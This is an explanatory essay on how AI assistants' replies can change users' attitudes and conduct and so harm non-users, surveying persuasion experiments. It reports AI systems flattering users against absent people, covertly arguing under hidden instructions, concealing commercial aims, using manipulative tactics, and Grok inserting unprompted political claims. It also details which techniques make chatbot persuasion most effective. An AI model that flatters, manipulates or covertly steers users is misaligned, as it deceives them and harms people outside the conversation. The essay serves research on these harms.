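# How an AI assistant should weigh harms that reach non-users through its users' attitudes

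## What it means to harm a non-user through a user's attitudes

A reply from an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude can change what the user believes, how she feels about somebody or what she habitually does. These changes can lead her to harm non-users, meaning people or animals who took no part in the conversation. Developers have to decide whether an assistant should consider such harms when it answers, how much weight it should give them, and what it should do differently as a result.

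Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her sister over the sale of their mother's house. She describes the quarrel to an assistant and asks whether she was right to cut off contact. The assistant replies that she was, that her sister crossed a line and that she has every right to protect her peace of mind. The woman had been unsure, but the reply settles her doubts and she never calls. Her sister, who would have welcomed a call, loses her closest relative and never learns that the assistant played a part.

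### Four links

For the sister to be harmed, a reply has to change the user's attitudes (beliefs, evaluations or settled dispositions), that change has to alter the user's conduct, and the conduct has to affect the sister badly. Any of these steps can fail to happen.

The assistant could instead have asked how the sister would describe the same argument, or pointed out that it had heard only one side. *TrustMI* (2026), a work on how assistants trust their users, treats such cases as a general class of request, in which someone else will bear the consequences and the assistant knows that person only through what the user says.

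A reply that endorses a user's view may not change it. She may have made up her mind weeks ago and only wanted someone to agree with her. She may give little weight to what chatbots say, or someone else may change her mind the next day.

People also act against their own opinions. The woman may stay convinced that she was right and call her sister anyway, because their mother's birthday is coming up and silence would be awkward. If she does stay silent, that may hurt nobody, and the sister may feel relieved. If the sister had been taking money from their mother, the break may have protected their mother. Whether the silence does harm depends on facts about the sister that the assistant mostly cannot see.

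The probability of harm is the product of the probabilities along the chain. Suppose one such reply in five shifts the user's view, one shift in ten changes what she does, and half of those changes hurt somebody. Then one such reply in a hundred does harm. These figures are invented, but they show why a harm of this kind can look negligible in any one conversation and still add up across very many.

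Harm has to be measured against a baseline. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) compare the actual world with two alternatives, one without the AI system and one with a more responsibly designed system. The system has done harm if the user or another person is worse off than in either alternative. The paper is about chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, but its definition also applies to ordinary assistants. The choice of alternative matters for the sister. Without an assistant, the woman might have asked a friend, who might have taken her side just as readily. In that case the sister is no worse off than in a world without chatbots, but she is worse off than in a world with a better one.

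Knox and colleagues add that merely failing to benefit someone is not a harm, but the distinction can be hard to draw. If an assistant stays neutral where a wise friend would have urged the woman to call, it can be described either as only failing to help the sister or as leaving her worse off than a better design would have.

### Neighbouring harms

Small changes to the story produce harms of a different sort.

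Suppose the assistant has access to the woman's email and itself sends the sister a message breaking off contact. The assistant now acts on the non-user directly, and the harm occurs whether or not the woman's opinion of her sister has moved at all. Researchers have begun to map harms of this sort. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies and found five ways in which an assistant built for one user comes to involve other people:

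- several people share one assistant
- an assistant writes to or negotiates with others for its user
- separate users depend on the same memory or servers
- the user's files and messages contain information about others
- microphones and cameras pick up whoever is nearby

None of the five involves a change in the user's mind. In this scheme, the sister would count as a person whose information has entered the conversation. The danger Chen and colleagues describe for such people is that the assistant exposes or infers something private about them. This gap is partly due to their selection rule, which required another person to become part of the assistant's operation.

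Or suppose the woman has already decided to end the relationship and asks for a letter so wounding that her sister will never write back. Here the assistant supplies the means for a purpose the user already had. *TrustMI* includes a similar case, in which a user wants to confront someone tonight and asks for the script. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the user wanted to do the harmful thing before the conversation began. Real exchanges often mix the two, since an assistant can write the letter and add that the sister deserves it.

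Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's model Claude should behave, draws a related distinction between a locksmith who breaks into a house and one who teaches a lockpicking class to someone who then breaks into a house. It treats the second as less culpable. The assistant in the sister's case is closer to a third locksmith, who teaches nothing but listens to a customer's grievance about his neighbour and assures him that the neighbour has it coming. Philosophers disagree about how much such a harm should count, given that it passes through the customer's own free choice.

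The user may suffer too, since she has also lost a sister, but her loss should be considered separately from her sister's. A rule requiring assistants to look after the user's long-term interests would protect the sister only where the two women's interests coincide. If the user sleeps better and feels freer after the break, the outcome would count as a success under that rule, even though her sister is worse off.

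### Who the non-users are

Relatives are the easiest non-users to picture, but the chain can end with quite different victims:

- A partner or relative: a man asks whether his wife's late evenings at work should worry him, comes away sure that they should, and starts reading her messages.
- A social group: a landlord takes a loose answer about immigrants and crime as confirmation of what she already suspected, and stops replying to applicants with foreign names.
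- Fellow voters: a user gets a slanted account of a ballot measure and votes on the strength of it. If enough people do the same, everyone in the state lives with the result.
- People exposed to an infection: a father concludes from a conversation that his son's measles vaccination can wait. The boy catches measles and passes it on, in a waiting room, to a baby too young for the vaccine.
- Animals: an angler asks whether fish feel pain, accepts a confident no, and gives up killing his catch quickly.

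The wife is one identifiable person whom the user knows. In the baby and ballot cases, the harm is diffuse, meaning it is thinly spread. The baby could have been anybody's, and no single vote makes a traceable difference.

Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). About 5.75% of US conversations on its consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Only about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. Any influence the assistant has on elections therefore probably comes mostly through ordinary questions about issues and candidates.

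Writers disagree about which non-users to count, and mostly don't argue for their positions. Knox and colleagues consider only harms to humans. Anthropic says Claude should also weigh harms to "non-human beings", and names animal welfare as one of the values at stake.

### A place in a taxonomy, and no way to object

*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, June 2026) comes closest to naming harms through attitudes. It distinguishes three types of "affective" harm, which arises because humans have emotions. A person's feelings may slowly come to reflect the system's shaping instead of her own history. A system may systematically misread the emotions of particular social groups. And a system may damage relationships between people, which the paper calls relational harm. This type includes harm to third parties, one-sided attachment to the system, and loss of patience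 for the friction of human company.

They also sort harms by who bears them (an individual, a group, a third party or society) and by how long they take to develop. Third parties appear in this grid only under conversational systems. The entry for a single exchange is "sycophantic triangulation". Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user beyond what the facts support, and triangulation here means siding with the user against someone who is absent. The entry for long-term use is the undermining of relations between humans.

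The sister fits both entries, but the baby in the waiting room and the fish do not. They have no relationship with the user to spoil, and the beliefs that hurt them may have involved little emotion. The taxonomy focuses on feelings, but much of the harm done through attitudes comes from plain factual beliefs. Ifländer and colleagues also hold that harms above the individual level differ in kind from harms to individuals. This seems doubtful in the sister's case, because losing a sister is an ordinary harm to one person, and only the way it came about is unusual.

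Their account is conceptual, with no new data. Their evidence for the effect on third parties comes mainly from work by Myra Cheng and colleagues, who found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that flattering replies made people less willing to make up after a quarrel.

One part of their argument needs no experiment. The people harmed never used the system, so they cannot contest its influence or even identify it. The sister knows only that she no longer gets calls, and she cannot complain about a conversation she doesn't know took place. She cannot rate the reply, because the rating buttons appear on the user's screen, and switching assistants herself would not change the one her sister uses. Economists call harm to someone outside a transaction a negative externality. Their usual example is factory smoke, which the neighbors can see, whereas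 the sister cannot see the conversation that affected her.

There are partial exceptions. The woman may later regret the break and report the reply herself, or show her sister the transcript. Campaigners can speak for animals or for a minority in general terms, though they cannot identify the conversation that caused the harm.

### Ratings, specifications and experiments

The missing complaint matters because developers train assistants on people's reactions to them. In the standard method, the developer starts with a model that has learned to predict text and has it write several replies to the same message. People then say which reply they prefer. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model to predict how highly a person would rate a reply. This predicted rating is called the reward, and the developer then adjusts the assistant so that its replies earn higher rewards.

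The sister has no role in this procedure. Chen and colleagues point out that the standard format for training conversations has a single "user" role for all human input, and that training commonly reduces feedback to a single score. Ifländer and colleagues add that raters judge individual replies, cannot see effects that build up over months, and tend to reward warmth and agreement. As an example of what can result, Knox and colleagues recount that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after finding that it aimed to please by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

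Developers also publish behaviour specifications, which describe how their models should behave. Examples are Anthropic's constitution and the Model Spec, which OpenAI revised in October 2026 and describes in similar terms in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Both cover effects on people other than the user. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models following the revised Spec should account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions and attend to the circumstances of those affected. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

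*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an example from the Spec that comes close to the sister's case. When a user is about to send an angry email, the model may help her reflect but should not decide for her. The email's recipient is a non-user, but the passage's reason for reflection is that the sender might regret sending it.

A specification records what is intended, but finding out how replies affect people takes experiments, and randomized experiments are the most informative. People who ask a chatbot to approve of a family rift may already be closer to one than people who do not ask, so comparing the two groups would reveal little about the chatbot's effect. Randomized experiments avoid this problem by assigning people to groups by chance. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) randomly assigned 1,035 people in the US and UK to different versions of an assistant. Some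 versions supported the user's wellbeing, while others subtly steered the user towards a goal that served the system's owner. Apart from the version they used, the groups should differ only by chance, so a sufficiently large difference in their beliefs afterwards can be attributed to the assistant.

A comparison group also helps because opinions drift anyway. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot pushed one group towards stricter moral judgements and another towards more lenient ones, while a third group served as a control. The researchers took ratings at three points in time to check whether any shift lasted. Both designs measure changes in the user, but neither measures the effect on someone like the sister.

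Studies report their results on different scales, so researchers often convert them into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people normally differ:

effect size = (average in the treated group − average in the control group) ÷ SD

Suppose people rate their willingness to call an estranged sister from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation (SD) of 20 points. If the control group averages 60 and the group with the flattering assistant averages 56, the effect is −0.2 SD. The typical person in the flattered group is then about as willing to call as someone at the 42nd percentile of the control group. By a common convention, 0.2 SD is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

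A small average change in attitude can cause a large proportional increase in harmful conduct when that conduct is rare. Suppose people cut off a sister only when their warmth towards her falls more than two standard deviations below the initial average. If warmth is normally distributed, about 2.3% of people are in that position. If everyone's warmth then falls by 0.2 standard deviations, the share rises to about 3.6%, an increase of more than half. An average also doesn't show how the change is distributed. A four-point drop could mean that everyone cooled by four points, or that one person in ten cooled by forty and the rest did not change.

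## How far conversations with an assistant change what users think

Researchers have measured the first link, the effect of an assistant's replies on users' attitudes, mostly with chatbots instructed to change people's minds. This differs greatly from a woman asking an assistant about her sister, but it indicates how strong the influence can get. Fewer studies test arguments hidden in everyday use, or examine slants that users don't notice and developers may not intend.

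### Chatbots that argue openly

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. On average across versions of the experiment, their final ratings were 9.4 points closer to the model's position than those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

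Some participants only read a 200-word message that the model had written. Conversation moved people 41% more than the message did with GPT-4o (about three points more) and 52% more with GPT-4.5 (about three and a half points more). These figures imply that the message alone moved people by about seven points, so most of the effect seems to come from reading a decent argument, and the back-and-forth adds to it.

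The researchers also varied the models and their instructions to see what makes a chatbot more persuasive:

- Training for persuasion: a second model learned to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion, and the chatbot sent whichever of a dozen or more drafts scored best. This added 2.3 points with open-source models and 0.6 with commercial ones.
- Instructions to rely on facts and evidence: these added 2.3 points compared with simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.
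- Size: ten times as much computing power in training went with a gain of 1.6 points.
- Personal details about the user: these added 0.4 points.

Tailoring messages to the individual, often the focus of fears about AI persuasion, mattered least. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, worked less well than simply instructing the AI to persuade. The number of factual claims mattered much more. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effect between versions of the experiment.

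Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims with a web-searching model whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% as accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved people by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start, but nearly 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

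A persuasive model seems to make more false claims because it makes more claims overall, not because falsehoods persuade better than truths. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A developer could therefore insist on accuracy without losing much helpful influence. But a persuasive chatbot can also leave people with false beliefs that played no part in persuading them. Someone like the father in the measles case could pick up such a belief and act on it later.

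### A hidden argument in everyday use

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the topic and paid people to discuss it. In ordinary use, the user has to bring up the topic, or the chatbot has to raise it unprompted, which can seem odd. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

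Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a more discreet version. They built their own chatbot platform, with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of getting used to the platform, 3,160 people entered the experiment proper. The researchers divided them at random into three groups for the next eight weeks:

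- 1,422 people had an assistant with a secret instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, meaning regular cash payments to everyone without conditions.
- 1,106 people had the ordinary assistant.
- 632 people had the ordinary assistant and then, within the final survey, one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The secret instruction allowed the assistant to add a sentence or two about basic income, at most once per conversation, if the conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation. Velez and colleagues picked basic income because few Americans have fixed opinions on it and it fits into many everyday questions about money and work.

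Eight weeks of the hidden argument moved people's views by 0.034 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. The researchers also treated a question about payments of $1,500 a month as a ballot proposal. The hidden argument shifted support by 1 percentage point (indistinguishable from zero), and the open conversation shifted it by 21. These are survey answers rather than votes. Other work, such as *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), gives people a real petition to sign.

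### Where the tenfold gap comes from

Part of the gap arises because many people never encountered the hidden argument. After five weeks, only a third of the hidden-argument group had heard basic income mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but four in ten still never encountered a mention of basic income. Only about 3.4% of the group's conversations mentioned it. Other political topics would have offered even fewer openings, since questions about immigration made up 0.3% of conversations on the platform and questions about abortion 0.04%.

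It is possible to correct for this. The secret instruction raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only those people, its effect on them was about

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

That is twice the original figure but still only a fifth of the effect of an open conversation.

Time may explain another part of the gap. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, whereas someone in the hidden-argument group might have last heard about basic income weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument in the 24 hours before the survey, the corrected effect was 0.14 SD. This figure is unreliable because these people selected themselves by what they talked about. If it is accurate, it suggests that three factors of roughly similar size produced the gap: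 half the people never got the message, its effect had faded for many who did, and the message was weak.

The transcripts show how weak the message was. Sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation in the hidden version and 212 in the open one. People whose earlier chats had suggested many openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as people with few, but their views moved no further. Weekly surveys also showed no sign that the effect was building up.

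Hiding the argument can make an assistant less persuasive, and users may still partly notice the attempt. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 55.5% of participants picked a sponsored product when the chatbot promoted it under an explicit label, compared with 40.7% when the chatbot had to conceal that it was selling. Velez and colleagues found that the hidden-argument group was 0.13 SD more inclined to say the assistant was trying to persuade them and 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it to a friend, although they used it about as much as the others did.

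The laboratory figures may also be high because of who takes part. When the researchers tried the same two models on members of Prolific, a panel of paid survey-takers, a single conversation about basic income shifted their views by 0.56 SD with one model and 0.82 SD with the other, compared with 0.36 SD for the voters in the main experiment. Some of any such shift may be politeness, because the voters answered the same three questions just before and just after a conversation that plainly aimed to change their answers.

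Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. This seems right for a company that wants to shift opinion quietly, at least if it only instructs its model rather than training it. The researchers did not train their models to be more persuasive, and a company that cared less about being caught could have its assistant argue harder. The result is less reassuring about users who bring up the topic themselves and want to discuss it at length.

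### How long the changes last

Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks after the first but dropped it because the hidden effect was so small. So nobody knows how much of the open conversation's 0.36 SD effect lasted, though other experiments give some idea.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), 2,782 people rated their attitudes again five to ten months after talking to an AI or a human persuader. By then, the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

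In an earlier pilot on their platform, Velez and colleagues asked 4,423 people to discuss social media with the assistant. It argued to half of them that social media is good for mental health and gave the other half a balanced account. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested whether a reflective conversation with an AI could make people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. It followed 400 people for two weeks.

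| Study | Attitude | Time since the first measurement | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable* | readiness to admit error | 2 weeks | about 100% |
| Velez and colleagues, pilot | views on social media | 3 weeks | 58% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | political issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Velez and colleagues, pilot | views on social media | about 9 weeks | 16%, no longer distinguishable from zero |
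| *AI out-persuades expert humans* | attitudes in three studies | 5–10 months | 14% |

If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded as much as the effects Hackenburg and colleagues measured, about 0.14 SD would remain after a month, which is four times the hidden effect rather than ten times.

Changes in moral judgements may last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, the gap between a persuasive and a neutral chatbot on an index of opinion change was 0.11 immediately after the conversation and 0.13 two weeks later. But the comparison involved only about fifty people, and the later result was barely statistically significant. It's hard to say whether this experiment and the one on humility are real exceptions, since two weeks may be too short for the effects to fade much.

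In the social media pilot, people who had heard the favourable case became less inclined to think that scientists agree social media is harmful. This shift faded more slowly than most of the others, and about half of it remained eight weeks after the pilot. The result comes from one of five survey questions in a test that the researchers had not registered in advance, so it is only a hint. If it held up, it would matter because someone who misremembers what scientists think has little reason to check again.

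The fading of a conversation's effect protects non-users less when the user acts soon. The father who puts off his son's vaccination decides within days of the conversation, when most of the effect remains. The angler does harm only if he changes his habits permanently, so a belief that fades within two months matters much less in his case.

### Suggestions in the user's own writing

A hidden influence is not necessarily weak. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people, in which biased autocomplete suggestions shifted users' attitudes. An earlier experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), had a similar result. It had 1,506 people write about whether social media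 is good for society, and an opinionated writing assistant shifted both what people wrote and what they said they believed afterwards.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first of the new experiments, in which 1,485 participants wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. One group wrote unaided. Another saw autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words, all favouring the tests, which they could accept with the tab key. A third read the AI's arguments as a list before starting. On a five-point scale, people with the biased autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote unaided. The list had a weaker effect.

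The autocomplete effect looks about as large as that of the open conversation about basic income, which moved people by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, though the two effects were measured on different scales. Hardly anyone noticed the autocomplete effect. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three-quarters of those who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". The result probably differed from that of the eight-week experiment because everyone had to write about the topic and repeatedly saw the biased text as they wrote.

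In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how each person's opinion changed. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, the AI's suggestions leaned liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and conservative on felons' voting rights and fracking. On all four topics, opinions moved towards the AI's position. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and explained it to others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift.

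The cause of this shift is unclear. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, or infer their opinions from it, or the AI's points may come to mind more easily. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggestions, which suggests that seeing the suggestions is enough. But participants chose whether to accept suggestions, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison between the groups. The researchers measured attitudes only in the short term, so the effect may fade as quickly as others do.

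Warnings have worked better in other settings. In a medical task, Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) found that stressing how often an AI is wrong, rather than how often it is right, made people less likely to follow its mistakes or adopt its biases. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports that people are less persuaded by chatbots they think are politically biased. Perhaps warnings help more when people are judging someone else's advice than when the advice has become part of a sentence they are writing, but no experiment has directly compared the two.

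The users did not notice the influence, but the researchers had built the bias in deliberately. A real autocomplete feature might have a weaker slant or none.

### A slant in plain factual answers

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an assistant that is just answering a question. Its 1,912 American participants read summaries of two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to departments of ethnic studies. Some of the summaries came from Wikipedia and others from GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrote one set in response to a neutral request and two more after the researchers gave it liberal or conservative opinions to write from. All the summaries were factually accurate and differed only in framing and emphasis.

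Afterwards, participants answered questions about related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of the summaries generated by a neutral request averaged 3.57, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. Readers of the deliberately liberal summaries averaged 3.67, and readers of the deliberately conservative ones averaged 3.36.

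The 0.14 SD effect is fragile. When the researchers looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the neutral-request summaries had no significant effect in any group. Smaller groups make effects harder to detect, but a further statistical test moderately supported the conclusion that there was no effect. The liberal summaries, by contrast, affected all three groups.

The choice of events probably also contributed to the effect. In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Karell says that the team picked events most people know little about, and that using the September 11 attacks would probably have produced no effect. He also calls the effects modest and says further research is needed to find out whether they accumulate over many uses.

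The baseline was Wikipedia, whose editors also have to choose what to emphasise, so we can't tell from the experiment whether GPT-4o pulled readers away from a balanced view or towards one. Any summary of a strike will give more space to either the workers' grievances or the disruption, so an assistant can't avoid this kind of influence by sticking to the facts.

### An assistant that is not trying to persuade

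Ordinary replies often resemble persuasion even when nobody has asked for it. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) audited five models in everyday conversations and found persuasive techniques in virtually all of the conversations, mostly appeals to logic and numbers. Conversations about mental health contained more appeals to emotion. The audit didn't measure whether the replies changed users' opinions. But if factual claims account for most of a model's persuasive effect, as Hackenburg and colleagues found, ordinary informative answers could change opinions too. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that spoken conversations with a model shifted opinions even without instructions to persuade, and that the size and direction of the shift depended on the model's stance.

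If a user has no firm view on a subject, a reasonable guess is that one ordinary answer shifts their attitude by between zero and about 0.15 standard deviations, and that much of the shift fades within a month or two. This estimate relies heavily on one experiment with one model, which developers have long since replaced.

The guess applies only loosely to the woman and her sister. The hidden argument about basic income had a weak effect partly because it rarely came up and never got more than a sentence or two. She raises the quarrel herself and may discuss it for half an hour, so her conversation is closer to the open experiments in length and attention. But she has known her sister all her life, and people are harder to persuade about things they know well. Experiments on sycophancy in personal advice are more relevant to her case than any about strikes or basic income.

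The same influence can make users better informed or kinder. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 SD. The dialogues about intellectual humility had an effect of about 0.4 SD. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) concerns an attitude that directly affects non-users. An assistant that tried not to change any attitude would give up such benefits and leave the father's mistake about measles uncorrected.

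In each of these cases, however, researchers had designed the conversation to produce the improvement, so the results do not show whether ordinary replies improve users' attitudes towards other people more often than they worsen them.

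## Whether changed attitudes become changed conduct

A changed opinion harms the sister only if the woman also acts differently. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only opinions, because people can rate their agreement in seconds but act later, when researchers aren't watching. A few recent experiments also record what people do, and in several of them changes in opinion and changes in action did not correspond.

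### Signing a petition

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments, from September 2025 and March 2026, with 14,779 adults in the UK. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of eight real petitions, on causes such as proportional representation, the treatment of mother pigs and the right of asylum seekers to work. About four in five then talked for roughly seven minutes with a model instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. The others talked with a model about a neutral topic such as recycling. A signature counted only if the person opened a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive campaign emails and clicked the button.

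The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. People in the first experiment also gave 8 pence more of their study bonus to the organisation behind the petition. Support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment, which is small by the usual convention.

The researchers had varied the models and their instructions, producing 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment and eight in the second. They knew how far each version moved support and how far it moved signing. Across versions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. If actions simply followed opinions, the versions that moved support most should also have moved signing most.

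The correlation doesn't show that a person's opinion has no bearing on what she signs, because it compares versions of a chatbot rather than people. It also rests on very few data points. With 15 versions, the usual formula gives a range of about −0.5 to 0.5 for the true correlation, and with eight versions the range is wider. The eight versions also raised signing by fairly similar amounts, so there was little variation for anything to correlate with. The evidence on the effects of information is more convincing.

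### Why facts moved opinions and not actions

In both experiments, versions from which people said they had learned more also tended to change opinions more (a correlation of about 0.86), but how much people said they had learned had no detectable relation to signing. In the first experiment, instructions to supply facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 for a random assortment of other persuasive instructions, but the two raised signing about equally. In the second, the version that relied on facts about the issue was among the best of the eight at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures.

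The most likely explanation is that the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions moved mostly among those who had not supported the petition, and signing rose mostly among those who already had. With the petition about pigs, for example, someone who sees no problem with current farming may learn a good deal and move from 2 to 4 on the seven-point scale, but still wouldn't sign. Someone who started at 6 had little to learn, but she had never got round to acting on her view, and the conversation gave her an occasion to do so. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilisation.

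The researchers checked that the pattern did not arise merely because supporters had no room to move up the scale. But the comparison of supporters with others was exploratory, so the explanation is less certain than the finding.

The instructions that worked best on signing dealt with the act itself:

- Free choice among all the strategies: 23.7 points
- Helping the person plan when, where and how to act: 21.2 points
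- Leading the person through increasingly specific promises: 20.6 points
- Facts about the issue: 16.2 points

Even the last of these effects is large. Conversations with more facts produced no more signatures than other conversations leading up to the same request, though the facts did not stop people from acting.

Assistants help people plan all the time, even when no one has told them to persuade. Suppose the woman has been angry with her sister for months and asks how to get through their mother's birthday. The assistant suggests muting the family chat and sending a one-line reply the following week. Her opinion of her sister hasn't changed, but she now has a plan for not talking to her.

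### Giving money

Much of the same team tested a different action in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Of the 2,888 participants, 1,528 talked with Claude Opus 4.6, 1,019 with one of 18 professional canvassers, and 341 with a chatbot about a neutral topic. Each participant then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity, and they earned £140 an hour for taking part.

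The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the neutral conversation, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts, since it increased the share of people who gave anything by only 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did. The canvassers had to type, which is not how they usually raise money, so the comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage over them, but this does not affect the AI's gain over the neutral conversation.

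This AI also relied on facts, but these were about what a donation achieves. Perhaps information prompts action when it is about the action and not just the cause. The experiment can't show whether this is right, because no version of the AI used another strategy.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, only about 14% of the AI's effect on political opinions was left. The donors received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much the donors gave this time.

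"Not detectable" allows for a small effect. If the effect on donations had faded as much as the effect on opinions, about 3 pence would have remained. The original experiment had a margin of error of nearly 5 pence, so a follow-up with fewer people would probably have missed an effect of that size.

Save the Children kept the first donation, though, so the fading did not undo what people had already done.

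### Investments, supplements and insults

Petitions and donations might be special cases. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured beliefs and actions on three topics among 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was instructed to promote one option. In one version, it was also instructed to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear. Other participants read cards that also favoured one option. The petitions, funds and food supplements were invented, but participants did not know this when they decided whether to act.

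The table compares the cards with the openly manipulative version of the chatbot. "Changed sides" counts only people who started on the other side.

| Subject | Changed sides (cards → chatbot) | Action | Acted (cards → chatbot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% → 49% | agreed to sign a petition | 34% → 40% |
| Public policy | (as above) | donated part of a bonus | 12% → 15% |
| Finance | 35% → 65% | invested a bonus | 52% → 62% |
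| Health | 46% → 55% | gave up part of a bonus for a supplement | 10% → 11% |

In finance, both beliefs and actions changed. In health, the chatbot changed more people's preferences, but the difference in how many paid for the supplement could easily be due to chance. The donation results in the policy experiment are also inconclusive. So few people paid in either case that a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. The health conversations were also unusual, since participants found the chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable.

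Unlike the actions above, abusive commenting hurts people. *Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied it on Reddit. The researchers worked with the moderators of seven large communities and invited people whose abusive comments the moderators had removed to talk with a chatbot about how they behave online. The experiment had 893 participants, and a control group agreed to take part but had no conversation.

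After the researchers made the chatbot less preachy, users reflected on their own behaviour in some way in 34% of conversations, and a few promised to do better. But over the four weeks after the removed comment, those who had talked with the chatbot were not measurably less abusive than the control group, and were about as likely to have further comments removed.

The people who reflected may have only been polite, or they may have meant it and slipped back. Foote and colleagues found some support for a third explanation: people with the worst records tended to have hostile conversations, so those who reflected may have had little abuse left to give up. The typical conversation also had only three messages from each side, and the models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now very old. The experiment shows that a few sincere-sounding sentences prove little about later conduct. It does not show whether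 a chatbot that took the user's side would have made the abuse worse.

### Choices that changed without a clear change of attitude

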